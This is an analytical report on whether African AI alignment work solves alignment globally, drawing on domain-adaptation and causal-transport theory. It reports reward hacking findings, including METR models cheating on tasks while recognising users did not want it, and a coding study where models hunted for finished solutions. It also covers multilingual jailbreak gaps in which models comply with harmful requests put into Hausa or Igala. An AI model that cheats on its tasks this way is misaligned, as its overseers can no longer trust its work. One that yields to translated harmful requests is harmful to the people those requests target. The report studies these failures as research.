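# Whether regional work on AI alignment is work for all of humanity

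## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend and value. A handful of companies build the most capable systems and people on every continent use them, so it matters whether alignment is one problem for the whole world or a different problem in each place. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (February 2026), Ireri, Abungu and seven colleagues wrote that addressing alignment problems in African contexts "implies addressing them for humanity at large", because the "underlying mechanisms of failure are shared across all borders". This report uses "the shared-failure claim" for the view that alignment failures have the same causes everywhere, so regional alignment work is global work.

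Gathoni Ireri, the lead author, is a junior research scholar at the ILINA Program, a Kenyan AI governance organisation, and a research assistant at the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative, according to her Tech Policy Press contributor page. Cecil Abungu coordinates ILINA while studying for a doctorate at Cambridge, according to LawAI's page on Abungu.

Most of their paper is about differences between regions. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and developers use evaluations to judge whether a model is safe to release. Ireri and colleagues object that developers design nearly all of these tests for Western conditions. A model that passes may then be used in a hospital with unreliable electricity and too few staff, where nobody has tested it. They call this the portability gap. They also object to the usual definition of a catastrophe, hundreds of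 billions of dollars in damage, because a loss of 200 billion dollars would be about 6 per cent of Britain's yearly output but about 150 per cent of Kenya's. They propose counting harm as severe if it costs a country 5 per cent of its GDP, or if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people.

The claim about alignment appears in the fourth of seven parts, in answer to a narrower question, whether an AI system could come to act against human intentions in some specifically African way. The group says no, because training methods, model designs and basic human drives are common to all regions. The claim therefore covers only misalignment, and the group insists that regions do differ on power cuts, weak clinics and thin state budgets. The abstract is also more cautious than the sentence that gives the claim its force. There the group writes only that Africa is "more likely to expose universal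 failure modes" than to produce new ones. Exposing a fault is much less than addressing it for humanity, and much of the dispute is about that difference.

### How one model comes to serve many regions

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of building a general-purpose model. Developers collect and clean text from across the internet. They then pre-train the model, which means letting it find patterns in billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations could afford to do that separately for each language or country, so one model has to serve many of them.

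The text used to train models at this stage is mostly English. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, was trained on documents that were about 90 per cent English, although English makes up only about 40 per cent of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Developers seldom publish the mix of languages they use, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimates it by having each model write 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and counting the languages that come out. For Llama 2, the method ranked the languages in much the same order as the published figures (a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). All the open-weight models in the comparison, meaning models that anyone can download, produced a much higher share of English than the web contains.

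All African languages together account for less than 0.5 per cent of the documents in FineWeb2, a huge collection of web text in languages other than English, while Russian alone accounts for 13.3 per cent (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026, *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*). This shortage affects ordinary tasks. Takase and Honda gave models the same school mathematics problems in eleven languages, and Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 95.6 per cent of them in English and 74.4 per cent in Swahili.

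After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to try to instil the behaviour they want. Training rewards answers that people rate highly or that do well against a written standard. Models also learn refusal at this stage, which means declining requests for help with something harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes a recent example of the whole sequence. The company trained the model on public web pages, private datasets and machine-written text, fine-tuned it towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, and ran most of the pre-release evaluations in-house. The card also states, without elaborating, that "Output quality varies by language".

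The model is then released almost everywhere at once. OpenAI has said that its ChatGPT users are increasing faster in Africa than in any other region, according to The Week's *Africa's AI challenge*, and in January 2026 the company and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million programme to put AI tools into 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. A nurse in one of those clinics and an office worker in London may well be using the same trained model. A fault in it would reach both of them, and a correction might too, which makes the shared-failure claim plausible at first sight.

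### Mechanism, trigger and the words around them

The definition of alignment at the head of this section does not specify whose intentions count, and Bengio and colleagues note that they can be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that scientists do not know what goals, if any, today's models have, so researchers mostly work with the simpler aim of "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". For example, if the nurse asks her clinic's assistant for the dose of an unfamiliar drug, an aligned assistant gives a dose it has good grounds for or admits that it does not know, while a misaligned one makes up a figure because a figure looks helpful.

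A model may behave this way because of a failure mechanism, the process inside training or the model that produces bad behaviour. For example, the people who rated its answers during fine-tuning may have preferred confident ones. The developer wanted accuracy, but training rewarded confidence, so the model became good at sounding sure. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means doing well on a measure without achieving its purpose. Ireri and colleagues write that a model will exploit a metric "whether deployed in Lagos or London".

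A trigger is the local condition that exposes the failure. In English the assistant's confidence does little harm, because most of its confident answers are right. When the nurse writes in Hausa, in which the assistant is less accurate, its confident answer is wrong. The mechanism is present in both conversations but visible only in the second.

Many triggers arise from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A diagnostic model trained on European and North American patients will too readily treat fever as a sign of influenza in a district where malaria is common. Ireri and colleagues report that only about 1 per cent of the world's health data comes from African countries, so this shift is normal for medicine in Africa. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues for treating such shifts as a safety concern,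 whereas engineers have tended to see them only as a loss of performance.

A low-resource language has little digital text and few tools for training and testing models. For example, the Nigerian language Igala is almost absent from the standard research datasets. Even widely spoken languages can be low-resource. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers but far less text and fewer tools than European languages with many fewer speakers. Of Africa's more than 2,000 languages, Azime and colleagues found 58 that had enough resources to be ranked for inclusion in AI safety tests. They put all the others in a category called "foundational support needed".

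What follows depends mostly on the distinction between mechanism and trigger, which is not always clear. Ireri and colleagues treat distribution shift in two ways. At one point they describe it as revealing a misalignment that already exists, and at another they list failures "due to distributional shift" alongside reward hacking, as a separate kind of failure. If a shift only reveals misalignment, regions differ in which problems they bring to light, but not in the underlying problems. If it is part of the cause, the causes differ at least partly between regions, and the claim is weaker than it sounds.

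### Finding, repair and completeness

"Addressing" a problem can mean at least three things, and the shared-failure claim changes with each of them.

The weakest reading of the claim, which this report calls finding, is that regional work reveals failures that everyone shares. There is good evidence that this happens. *LSR* (2026) compared how models respond to harmful requests in English and in low-resource West African languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Igala. It concluded that a model that looks 90 per cent safe in English may comply with 45 to 65 per cent of such requests in the West African languages. The paper measured this gap, but its explanation is a conjecture. It suggests that models learned to spot certain English phrasings, such as a dangerous question presented as research for a historical novel, and are less cautious when the same phrasing appears in a language with little training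 coverage. The gap matters outside West Africa too, since anyone with a translation tool can put a request into Hausa.

Yet the measurement did not change any of those models. The stronger reading, repair, is that regional work fixes the failure everywhere. For that to be true, someone who can retrain the model must also act on the discovery, and the correction must transfer, meaning that the trained behaviour must carry over to languages, harms or places that the training did not cover. A developer could teach its model to refuse harmful requests in Hausa and find that it still complies with them in Lao.

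A larger collection of tests has the same limit. In July 2026 the mobile operators' association GSMA published the results of a contest on the data-science platform Zindi, in which 320 people tried to make AI models misbehave in African languages. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* contains 4,216 verified attacks from more than 42,000 submissions. But tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* points out that the published material gives no failure rates for any model. The benchmark's usefulness depends on whether the companies that sell models in Africa run the tests and publish the results.

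Ireri and colleagues split a risk into a hazard (the source of danger), a vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do damage) and an exposure (the surface where the two meet), and they apply this to malaria. Between 1955 and 1966 the World Health Organization ran a global campaign to eradicate the disease, using much the same method everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where the hazard was the same but health systems were weaker and far more people were exposed. Ireri and colleagues use this example to explain how AI could magnify existing dangers, but it also applies to misalignment, because one remedy may not work everywhere even if the mechanism of failure is universal.

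The strongest reading of the claim is completeness, meaning that regional work leaves nothing else to repair. Local harm counts against this reading. Researchers call content that is harmful almost anywhere, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, global harm, while local harm depends on a community's culture or history. The Rwandan word for cockroach becomes harmful when it refers to people, as it did in the radio broadcasts that incited the genocide of 1994, and a team that tests models in Portuguese has no reason to think of it. *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* (Olofsson, 2026) describes UbuntuGuard, a safety test built from hostile questions written by 155 specialists in six countries, and reports that safety categories of Western origin miss harms of this kind. Ireri and colleagues do not assert completeness, and the rest of their paper would make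 little sense if they did. But "humanity at large" invites that reading, which their critics have most reason to attack.

### The rival view and what depends on it

Separability is the opposing view that a region can, or must, solve its alignment problems apart from other regions. Three practical questions depend on the choice between the two views: who should do the work, who should pay for it, and whether a test that a model passes in one place counts in another.

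The shared-failure claim is meant as an argument for African researchers to do more. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025), two of whose authors also make the claim, had already urged the continent to build "sovereign expert capacity". But if solving a problem in Nairobi solves it for humanity, so does solving it in San Francisco, and a finance ministry could fairly ask why it should fund any alignment research of its own. That question is easier to answer on the finding reading than on the repair reading, because African conditions bring out faults that English-language testing misses, so research there doesn't duplicate work done elsewhere.

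Doing the work is also different from controlling it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2025 exercise in which several governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenyan staff wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test material into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running the models itself. A team in that position can find many problems without being able to fix any of them.

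The same division affects who should pay. Ireri and colleagues estimate that hardware able to run the largest open-weight models costs between 40,000 and 300,000 dollars or more, even second-hand, and describe the fees for testing commercial models as a "safety tax" on African institutions. The Canadian and British governments already fund the African Hub on AI Safety in Cape Town through their development bodies, according to UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub*. These grants are development aid if regional repairs hold only locally. If the repairs hold everywhere, Canada and Britain are also buying safety for their own citizens, and the companies whose models improve should perhaps share the bill.

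The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told a meeting in Geneva in July 2026 that once countries agree on how to test AI, measure risk and assign responsibility, safety travels with the technology. Orembo (2026) disputes the assumption behind this in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. She argues that a model can pass every test its developer sets and still do damage elsewhere, because the institutions and people around it have changed even though the model has not. With AI tools on their way into Rwandan clinics, a health regulator in Kigali would have to decide whether to accept the developer's results or ask for the tests to be repeated in Kinyarwanda.

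## The argument from shared causes of failure

Ireri and colleagues base the shared-failure claim on an analysis of how models are trained. They describe training as an optimisation problem, in which a mathematical procedure repeatedly adjusts the model so that its outputs score better. Misalignment could enter through this procedure, the model's design, or the data that determine which outputs are possible and which count as best. They find nothing in any of the three that exists only in Africa, and conclude that there is no distinctly African kind of misalignment.

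### The optimisation method

Developers everywhere use much the same mathematics to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The group therefore infers that faults arising in the optimisation itself, especially reward hacking, are the same everywhere.

Earlier in 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins and gremlins, a silly case of reward hacking. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, retells OpenAI's explanation. The company had built a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and answers that mentioned mischievous creatures happened to score higher. The models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then spread the habit by fine-tuning newer models on their output.

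There is good evidence that the tendency is general. Nearly every model tested in Gui's *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), from American and Chinese developers alike, looked for a finished solution when a programming task was hard. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) offers the explanation that paying attention to what the grader rewards is a reliable way to score well under almost any reward function. The rate may vary widely between models, though. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6 per cent of the time, against 13.9 per cent for a sibling with additional reinforcement learning (training by reward), but treats the comparison as only suggestive. If it is right, a developer's choices change the rate more than twentyfold within one family of models. Those choices have nothing to do with geography, so the result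 doesn't weaken the group's case.

The trouble comes from the definition. For reward hacking Ireri and colleagues rely on Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, who define it as a relation between two scoring rules. One is the proxy that the system optimises and the other is what people actually want. Write J₁(π) for the score that a way of behaving π earns under the proxy, and J₂(π) for its true value. The pair is hackable if some change of behaviour from π to π′ raises the proxy score while lowering the true one:

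J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system may choose among all possible ways of behaving, including random mixtures of actions, a pair of scoring rules cannot be hacked only when one of them gives everything the same score. Almost any useful proxy can therefore be exploited in principle, in Lagos as in London. This strongly supports the optimisation step, but the proof shows only that a harmful change exists, and a given training run may never find it.

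When a system has only a limited number of fixed plans to choose from, however, whether reward hacking is possible can depend on what the owner values. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns one point for each room it cleans. In one household, a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 2. Any two rooms are worth more than any one, so the robot can never gain points by doing a worse job. If a second owner values the kitchen at 3, cleaning the attic and bedroom earns the robot two points for work worth 2.5, while cleaning the kitchen alone earns one point for work worth 3. Reward hacking is therefore possible in the second household, even though the robot and its scoring rule are the same in both.

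Ireri and colleagues could rightly reply that the susceptibility is still universal. But the failure comes from both the shared optimisation method and the gap between the score and what somebody wants, and that gap can differ from place to place.

### The design of the model

The group calls its second component "the function being optimised". This would normally mean the score, but the group uses it to mean model architectures, the basic designs of models. Most language models, wherever they are made, use an architecture called the transformer. Each architecture has inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to favour some patterns over others. According to Ireri and colleagues, these biases can produce goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues the wrong goal because that goal always coincided with the right one during training.

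Unlike reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the specification is correct, as Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They showed a large language model ten worked examples of arithmetic problems, each with exactly two unknown quantities, in which the computer asked for the missing values and then answered. Given the sum 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked, "What's 6?" It had learned to ask at least one question before answering, a rule that fitted the ten examples as well as the intended one did.

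The best-known case is a video game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a program for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a similar result with multiple-choice questions. The right answer in the training set was always option A, and the model learned to choose that position.

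Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for this kind of failure. Training must be varied enough to teach real skill, and some stand-in for the goal must match it in training but diverge from it afterwards. They consider both conditions so common that the outcome depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and its training algorithm. This favours the view that the architecture contributes to the failure.

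Still, an inductive bias can only select among the patterns that the training offers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general proof that training in an environment that fits more than one goal may lead to goal misgeneralisation, so the environment is part of the cause as well as the architecture. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether an agent's history across a sequence of training stages predicts the goal it will pursue, using agents trained in more than 100 different ways and each tried in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

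A medical example shows how a general cause of failure can take a local form. Rogero recalls a 2018 study of models that were supposed to detect pneumonia in chest scans. They had learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and they did much worse on scans from elsewhere. Rogero classes this as reward hacking, but it fits goal misgeneralisation at least as well, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on either label. Any image model could take such a shortcut, but which hospitals it learns to recognise depends on its training data, so a researcher who removed the shortcut from one model would have to look for a different one in the next.

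### African data as a part of human data

Ireri and colleagues concede that the data are the most difficult part of their case, because preferences, values and circumstances in Africa do differ from those elsewhere. They respond that every real dataset is an approximation drawn from one underlying distribution of humanity. People share the same basic needs, abilities and drives, so their actions fall within a universal range. African data are a subset of that range, overlapping with Western data in many places and diverging in others. They conclude that distribution shift reveals a misalignment that was already there.

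The idea that African data are human data is hard to object to, but it establishes less than the group needs. Ugandans drive on the left and Rwandans, next door, drive on the right. Both habits lie within the range of human behaviour and serve the same need to arrive safely, yet a model trained on the pooled records of all drivers could still give fatal advice on one side of the border. People who share this range can agree or disagree bitterly, and both sides of any political quarrel fall within it. Surveys are needed to find out whether people in different regions want the same things from AI.

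There is also a problem with the word "drawn". The classical theory of learning from samples, which the group cites for its underlying distribution, assumes that a model's training examples come from the same source as the cases it is later used on. But AI training data are far from an even sample of humanity. English dominates the text, and African countries contribute very little of the health data. A model can fit such data accurately and still be wrong about the people left out of it.

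The group argues that when an African company fine-tunes a general model on African examples, this only changes which of the model's possible behaviours training selects. In their view, any resulting change comes from familiar factors, namely the objective, the fine-tuning data, the architecture's biases and the conditions of use, and not from a local mechanism.

Model failures in every region can be traced to some mixture of objective, data, architecture and conditions of use, but this claim is so general that it is hard to imagine a failure that would contradict it. Two of these causes, data and conditions of use, also differ between regions. The argument therefore shows that failures in different regions have the same kinds of causes, which is weaker than showing that they have the same causes.

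### From a common cause to a common repair

The step from "the mechanisms are shared" to "addressing them here addresses them everywhere" needs a further premise, that a repair made in one place also reaches other places with the same mechanism. Ireri and colleagues do not argue for this premise. Bridges everywhere collapse because the load exceeds their strength, and knowing this helps engineers in every country diagnose failures, but reinforcing a bridge in Lagos does not strengthen one in London.

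Some evidence favours the premise. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the program became much better at pursuing it. Shah and colleagues fixed a similar fault in another game by lengthening the training episodes, which exposed the program to new situations. Both fixes added variety to training, which plausibly helps in general.

But Langosco and colleagues varied the coin's position because they already knew it was the shortcut. In a second game, a mouse had to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner of a maze. Small variations in the cheese's position did little, and the mouse kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. So the method may be general, but knowing what to vary may take local knowledge. A developer who doesn't know that a model has learned to associate illness with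 a certain hospital, or politeness with a certain dialect, has no particular reason to vary the hospitals or dialects in the training data.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method that is meant to get round this by training a system against a set of plausible scoring rules at once, so that it can't do well by exploiting a quirk of any single one. This is probably the best case for a shared fix for reward hacking, because the developer need not know in advance which loophole the system will find. But the set contains only rules that stay close enough to the true goal, and someone has to decide what that goal is, which for the cleaning robot means knowing something about the second owner's kitchen.

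More diverse training, a remedy for goal misgeneralisation, could encourage reward hacking. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which more diverse reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to reason about the reward itself instead of the task, though real training may not behave the same way.

Knowing the cause of reward hacking does not mean that anyone can cure it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from an American organisation that tests AI systems, describes models that cheated on tasks and, when asked, identified the cheating as something users did not want. Rogero reproduces METR's figures for different prompts, in which the rate of cheating was 80 per cent with the original wording and still 70 per cent when the prompt asked the model not to reward hack. Rogero also reports that Anthropic used training on human feedback to remove the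 bad behaviour that came with reward hacking, which worked in casual chats but not in more complex tasks. Since a fix can fail to carry over between kinds of task within a single model, it can't be assumed to carry over to models developed on another continent.

A better reason to expect common repairs, which the three-part argument hardly uses, is that people in different countries often use the same model. A correction prompted by a tester in Kigali therefore reaches users in London too, although only experiments can show whether it works on their requests. Separate models that two companies build on the transformer architecture share a mechanism, but correcting one model does not change the other.

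### Why work in Africa?

Even if shared causes of failure guaranteed shared fixes, fixes would carry over from San Francisco to Africa as well as the other way, and San Francisco has more of the models, money and researchers. The three-part argument gives no reason to favour African work, because it is meant to show that location makes no difference to the mechanism.

Ireri and colleagues reply that low-resource languages and distinct social and economic conditions "may trigger or expose these latent failures" in ways that other settings do not, and that the consequences may be worse in Africa.

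This is a good reply on the finding reading, and it can also support a limited form of repair. A car that starts in a Siberian winter will start in Madrid, where the cold is milder, so a Siberian test is more useful to Madrid than a Madrid test is to Siberia. But the Siberian test doesn't show that the car can handle the heat of a Spanish August. Scarcity of training text may resemble the cold. A safeguard that holds in Igala, for which the model has seen very little text, will probably hold in English, while one that holds in English may well fail in Igala. But an insult that is dangerous only in Rwanda is not a harder version of a problem in California, so solving it need not help anyone in California.

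The reply also undermines completeness. If African conditions reveal failures that Californian conditions hide, then conditions in Laos or Peru presumably reveal some that African conditions hide, and no region's conditions reveal them all. The group accepts something close to this when it denies that evaluations could ever cover all the ways models interact with the world.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) raises a harsher objection to completeness. The review found no attempts in the AI safety literature to address harm to Black people. It draws on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, whom she calls "Man", as representing all human beings. The finding concerns what researchers chose to study, so it can't show that failure mechanisms differ between groups. But it does show how work described as being for everyone, or for "humanity at large",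 can leave people out.

Other arguments for African work, such as neglect, don't depend on the shared-failure claim. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) reports that only 26.8 per cent of the states it measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and proposes an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. A contributor to a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, says that the people doing such work in Africa "can be counted on two hands". If that impression is even roughly right, one more researcher in Nairobi may add more than one more in San Francisco. Wiaterek and colleagues add that the damage from advanced AI is likely to be disproportionately severe in Africa. Both reasons would hold even if every failure mechanism turned out to be local, so they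 are a safer basis for a research budget than the claim that solutions found in Nairobi will work everywhere.

### AI as amplifier and AI as source

The same paper holds that tests do not carry over from one place to another and that misalignment is universal. These positions are consistent because they concern different kinds of danger.

For most of the paper, Ireri and colleagues treat AI as an amplifier of existing dangers. They count something as a severe AI risk only if the critical harm would not have happened without the AI system. For example, an armed group might use a model to write large amounts of material inciting ethnic violence, and spread it by radio and text message in a district where few people can check it. Whether anyone dies depends on the existing hatred, on who listens to the radio and on how quickly the authorities respond, and a laboratory test of the model's text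 in California covers none of these factors.

With misalignment, the group treats AI itself as the source of danger. The fault lies inside the model, which doesn't change from one country to another. The fault is therefore universal, even if the conditions that determine how much harm it causes are local.

The group's example of misalignment does not fit neatly into this division. In it, a model with skills in biology has safety training that does not hold in every language or against every trick, so the model could help someone design a toxic agent in a country with little regulatory oversight and overstretched hospitals. The model's failure to refuse may well have a universal cause. But the person who wants the toxic agent is also a source of danger, which makes the case at least partly one of malicious use, and weak oversight and full hospitals would increase the death toll. Most real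 cases will probably also combine a shared fault with local conditions that make the harm worse.

Later in the paper, the group warns that an alignment evaluation in a stable, artificial environment may miss how a model would misgeneralise its goals when data or resources suddenly become scarce, as they often do where African institutions use it. If so, finding no misalignment in one setting is weak evidence about another, even when the failure mechanism is the same in both. That is a strong argument for testing in Africa, but it counts against the repair reading. If researchers in Lagos retrained a model and then found no misalignment, they would have good evidence that it was safe to use in Lagos, but researchers in London would still have to run their own tests.

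## What theory says about carrying a result from one setting to another

Statisticians, economists and philosophers of science have long studied when a result from one place holds in another. Whether a model that passes in Lagos will also pass in London is a question of this kind, so their work helps to state more exactly what the shared-failure claim requires.

### A limit on error in the new setting

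Machine-learning researchers call the setting the training data came from the source, and the setting where the model will be used the target. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves a limit on how badly a program can do in the target. One of its examples is a spam filter that learns from many people's email and is then used for a new person. The theory covers programs that make yes-or-no decisions. A chatbot does much more, but its choice between refusing and answering a request fits the theory fairly well.

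Leaving aside a small allowance for estimating from samples, the limit is:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here h is the rule the program has learned, ε_T(h) is the share of decisions it gets wrong in the target, and ε_S(h) is the share it gets wrong in the source.

The term d measures how different the two sets of inputs are. Any two rules that the program might have learned disagree on some share of the source's requests and some share of the target's. Half of d is the largest gap between these two shares for any pair of rules. The gap matters because two rules may behave alike on every request in the source, so that no test there can tell them apart, but behave quite differently in the target. Researchers can estimate something close to d without judging any requests, by training another program to guess which setting each request came from. The better it guesses, the more the settings differ.

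The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule can achieve. If people in both places want the same decisions, one rule can satisfy everyone and λ is near zero.

The proof is short. Let h* be the rule with the lowest combined error. In the target, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most ½d higher in the target than in the source, where it is at most the sum of their errors. So the error of h in the target is at most its error in the source, plus ½d, plus the errors of h* in both places, which sum to λ.

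The theory guarantees an upper limit on the error, but the true error may be far below it. Ben-David and colleagues tried the theory on Amazon reviews. They trained a program to tell positive from negative reviews of one kind of product, then tested it on clothing reviews. When the program had learned from reviews of books or DVDs, the estimated distance between those reviews and the clothing reviews was alone well above one half, so the limit was higher than the error rate from tossing a coin. More distant sources did lead to more errors, so the theory still had some practical value.

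In that experiment the group ignored λ, reasoning that words of praise are much the same for books and shirts. They admit that in general nobody can estimate λ without judgements from the target setting, and that anyone with enough of those would not need to carry a rule over. This is a serious gap for AI safety, because λ is the term that depends on whether people in two regions want the same thing.

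### Two regions that differ in different ways

Suppose people in two regions send the same mix of requests but want opposite decisions on 10 per cent of them, such as requests for a rude poem about the head of state. Since the inputs are identical, d is zero. Every rule is wrong about each contested request in one region or the other, so λ is 0.10. A rule that is perfect for the first region therefore errs on 10 per cent of requests in the second, which is exactly the limit. A compromise rule could err on 5 per cent in each region, but no further work in the first region could bring the sum of the two error rates below 10 per cent.

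If the developer tells the model which region each request comes from, one rule can be right in both regions, and λ falls to zero. But two rules could then agree on every request from the first region and disagree on every request from the second, so half of d rises to 1 and the limit on the error becomes 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. If the developer lets the model use the region only for the contested requests, the limit returns to 10 per cent. However, the developer then has to learn from people in the second region which requests are contested and how they want the model to handle them.

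Making the regions look more alike may not solve the problem either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that reducing the difference between two sets of inputs may not be enough when no single rule does well on both. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes a case where reducing the difference seems to have made things worse. Researchers trained a network to produce features that did not reveal which setting an input came from. The lowest combined error a single rule could reach across both settings was much higher with those features than with the features of an ordinary pre-trained network.

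A second example has the opposite structure. The two regions now agree about every request, but 30 per cent of the second region's requests are in a language in which the model's safeguards fail half the time. The safeguards fail on 2 per cent of all other requests, and the first region sends only those. The figures are invented, though a failure rate of one half is within the range that *LSR* measured for West African languages. The second region's failure rate is:

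0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 50% = 16.4%

A developer who tests only in the first region will measure an error rate of 2 per cent. Here λ is zero, because one rule could serve everybody, and half of d is 0.30, so the upper limit on the error rate in the second region is 2 + 30 + 0 = 32 per cent. More work can remove this failure completely if it covers the missing language.

In this example, it matters a great deal which region the developer works in. Suppose the developer works in the second region instead and gets the overall failure rate there down to 2 per cent. Requests of the first region's kind make up 70 per cent of the total there, so even if all the remaining failures were among them, the first region's rate could not exceed 2 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.9 per cent. The standard limit does not reflect this advantage. It is 32 per cent either way, because d is the same in both directions.

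This quantifies the comparison with a car tested in a Siberian winter, and it is probably the best theoretical argument for the repair reading of the shared-failure claim. The argument depends on people in both regions agreeing about the requests, and on the region with more variety containing everything found in the other.

Ben-David and colleagues also calculate when data from elsewhere stop being useful. For a simple program that looks at 1,600 common words and word pairs, they put the threshold at about 3,130 labelled examples from the target, given a typical distance between settings. Beyond that, any amount of source data makes the guarantee worse. The threshold rises with the complexity of the program, so the figure does not apply to a large language model, but it suggests that a region with very little data gains most from borrowing. They also show that a mixture of several sources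 sometimes resembles the target better than any one source does, which gives even a developer whose next market is Laos a reason to add African data to a common pool.

### When the effect of a change carries over

A repair is an intervention in which somebody changes how a model is trained and expects a certain effect. The question is whether that effect will be the same elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call an effect transportable if researchers can work it out for a new population by combining experiments on another population with purely observational data from the new one.

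They imagine a trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment at each age. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall result will not hold there. But if people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, researchers can multiply the effect at each age by the share of New Yorkers who are that age, and add these up. The 16.4 per cent above comes from the same calculation, with language in place of age. With this method, a result can carry over between regions that differ a good deal. Researchers need to measure the local mix of people or requests, which takes much less work than repeating the experiment.

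The calculation depends on the assumption that each group responds the same way in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with skill in a language, which does not change the treatment's effect but tends to go with age. If New Yorkers are more skilled only because they learn languages younger, the Los Angeles result holds without adjustment, but if they are more skilled because they are older, it needs adjusting. The figures on skill can be identical in both cases, so choosing the right calculation requires knowing why the cities differ. A tester might similarly go wrong by measuring a model's failure rate on Hausa sentences that a computer translated from English and applying it to people in Kano who mix Hausa with English and slang.

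Carrying a result over is also harder when the treatment changes the mix. If a drug alters a patient's blood chemistry and the blood chemistry affects the disease, researchers need to know what the chemistry will be in the new city once people there take the drug. Similarly, if a developer improves refusals in English, people who want harmful help have a reason to switch to a language where refusals are weaker, so the 30 per cent in the example would no longer be a fixed share.

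Pearl and Bareinboim draw diagrams of causes and effects, and mark each variable whose mechanism might differ between two populations. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that its mechanism is the same in both. If every variable is marked, researchers can learn nothing about one population from an experiment in the other. The three-part argument of Ireri and colleagues in effect leaves the optimisation method and the model's design unmarked, which is reasonable. But the data and the conditions of use would need marks, as the group more or less accepts, and whether a repair carries over depends on how much of its effect comes through them.

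### Shared mechanisms and the extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* examines how scientists reason from a shared mechanism when they cannot experiment on the population they care about. Trott reviews the book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. One obstacle is that this reasoning can be circular. Researchers must study the target population to know that the mechanism is the same there, but if they can study it thoroughly, they have no need to extrapolate.

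Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes cancer in rats, but researchers did not find that it did so in mice. Nobody could ethically feed it to people to find out which animal they resembled, so researchers compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase is similar in all of them. In the second, mice neutralise the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not, so rats are the better guide to its effect on humans. Steel avoids the circle by comparing only the late stages at which important differences would show up, without tracing the whole process in humans.

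The mouse example is a reason to be cautious about the shared-failure claim. Mice share the first phase with humans, and it runs faster in them, yet the outcome is different. Similarly, showing that models everywhere share an optimisation method establishes only the equivalent of a shared first phase, so the models could still fail in different ways.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, doubts that Steel's method works for measures that nobody has tried in the target. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, and the question was what had caused it. But if nobody in a district has ever had a free bed net, a policy-maker who wants to know whether free nets will reduce malaria there has no statistics on whether people will hang them over their beds or fish with them. Khosrowi points out that populations can differ in how common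 a factor is, how strongly it acts, or whether it acts at all, and that adjusting for the first kind of difference is useless if the others are present. For example, extra lessons might help pupils in one place and harm them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs help.

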